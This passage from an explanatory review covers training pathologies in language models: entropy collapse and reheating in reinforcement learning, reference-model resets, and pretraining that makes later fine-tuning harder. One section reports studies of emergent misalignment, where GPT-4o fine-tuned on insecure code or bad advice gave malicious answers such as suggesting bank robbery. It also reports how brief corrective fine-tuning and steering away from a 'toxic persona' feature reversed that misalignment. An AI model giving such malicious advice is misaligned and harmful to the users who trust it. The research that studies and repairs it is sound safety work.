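*Internalize the Temperature* (2026) reports a more lasting repair. In a model with 8 billion weights, entropy fell sharply early in reinforcement learning and stayed low, while the reward improved more and more slowly. The researchers then "reheated" the model by training it briefly on its own outputs to build a higher temperature into its weights. When reinforcement learning resumed, the reward rose above that of a model that had continued without reheating. Reheating also worked better than sampling at a higher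 temperature after the collapse. Gradient updates with a different objective thus undid much of the collapse.

Others go back to an earlier state. *Long-MDR* (2026), which describes a system that searches for information over many steps, diagnoses collapse only if entropy keeps falling while the reward has levelled off, because entropy should fall as a model becomes rightly confident. Training then resumes from the weights and optimiser state saved before the collapse, with a lower learning rate and a larger bonus for varied answers. This changes several things at once and doesn't test whether the collapsed model could have recovered. The K2-Horizon team saw entropy collapse when they trained their smallest model on mathematics, and avoided it by alternating between mathematics and coding.

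A run can also stall because of the penalty meant to keep it stable. Many methods penalise the model for moving away from a fixed reference copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that after a few hundred updates this penalty can outweigh the reward. For a sampled token, its contribution to the update is

β(π_ref/π − 1)

where π is the probability that the model gives the token, π_ref is the reference copy's probability and β here sets the strength of the penalty. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the contribution is −0.75β, which pushes the probability back down.

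ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement-learning runs, periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained and clears the optimiser state. The two models then assign the same probabilities, so the penalty for differing from the reference starts again from zero. This reset leaves all the trained model's weights unchanged, unlike resets in game-playing agents, which give some layers new weights. Changing the objective lets the run improve again, so it had stalled where reward and penalty balanced, and the model did not have to lose anything it had learned.

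These studies all judge collapse and recovery by entropy and reward. None of them measures sharpness to show that the collapsed model was in a sharp minimum.

### Thirty-five updates to repair a misaligned model

Fine-tuning can also damage a language model by changing its behaviour while leaving its abilities largely intact. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). One model, fine-tuned only on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

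To test whether the damage was reversible, they took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct examples. They measured misalignment as the share of malicious or unethical answers to 44 questions. Fine-tuning on secure code reduced it to 0.1% after 35 updates at a batch size of four, and the remaining 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer. They report using 120 examples (35 full batches would be 140), about 2% of the number of insecure examples. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5% in the same number of updates.

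The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misaligned behaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 updates. The model trained on health advice no longer misbehaved broadly, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code.

To explain the speed, Wang and colleagues looked at the signals inside the model and found a direction, the "toxic persona" feature, that is active in text by morally dubious characters. It became more active in all the misaligned models, and pushing the signals away from it reduced misalignment without changing any weights. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four openly available models, where steering single features brought misalignment nearly back to its original rate. The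 fine-tuned models had evidently kept the ability to answer well, so repair only had to make them use it again.

When only 5% of the training data was bad, the same feature was already more active, even though the misalignment score was still zero. A low score after repair therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has returned to its original state.

Wang and colleagues did not measure sharpness or test for a barrier between the damaged and the repaired weights, so their results don't show whether the repaired model is in the original basin. They still contradict the general claim that gradient updates cannot repair a badly damaged model. The conditions favoured repair because the damaging fine-tuning was brief and the correct examples directly opposed it. Wang and colleagues warn that light fine-tuning may not remove other kinds of misalignment.

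### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Fine-tuning can also work less well on a model that has been pretrained for longer. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on the same examples of helpful conversation, the later one scored up to 3% lower at following instructions and about 2% lower on a test of science questions. It had dropped to the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

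Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a poor choice of rate doesn't explain the result. But the learning rate falls during pretraining, so later checkpoints had reached a lower rate than earlier ones. To remove this difference, they trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the rate to zero in every run. Then they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer.

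Their analysis of a simple linear network shows how this can happen even though every stage of pretraining helps. The network learns the patterns in its data one by one, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives noise another place to do harm. With noise of size γ in a network of width d, the net change in the loss is

(2dγ² − σ)σ

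If d = 100 and γ = 0.1, then 2dγ² is 2. A pattern of strength 3 lowers the loss after noise by 3, while one of strength 1 raises it by 1. Beyond some point, further pretraining adds only weak patterns, and noise or fine-tuning more than cancels out their benefit.

A lower learning rate in fine-tuning protects what the model already knows, but it can prevent it from learning the new task well. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is far fewer tokens per weight.

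Sensitivity to random noise reflects the average curvature over all directions rather than the largest Hessian eigenvalue. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) applied a similar measure to checkpoints from five language models by adding noise to the weights and recording how much the predictions changed. In a model with 14 million weights, the researchers confirmed that this measure follows the true sharpness. The measure rose during pretraining, and lowering the learning rate raised it further, much as the sharpness of Cohen's small networks rose after a cut in the rate. The researchers conclude that this sharpening causes the trouble with fine-tuning.

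An experiment that changes the sharpness supports them. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained a model with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, using SAM only in the last stage, while the learning rate was falling. When fine-tuned on code, the model forgot less than one trained without SAM that had made the same progress on the new task. This added about 10% to the compute needed for pretraining, compared with 100% for using SAM throughout.

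Sharpness thus has a measured link to trouble in later training, but a different one from the link the original claim proposes. Fine-tuning moved the overtrained models' weights easily, and because the loss rose steeply around those weights, a change of the same size destroyed more of what the models had learned.
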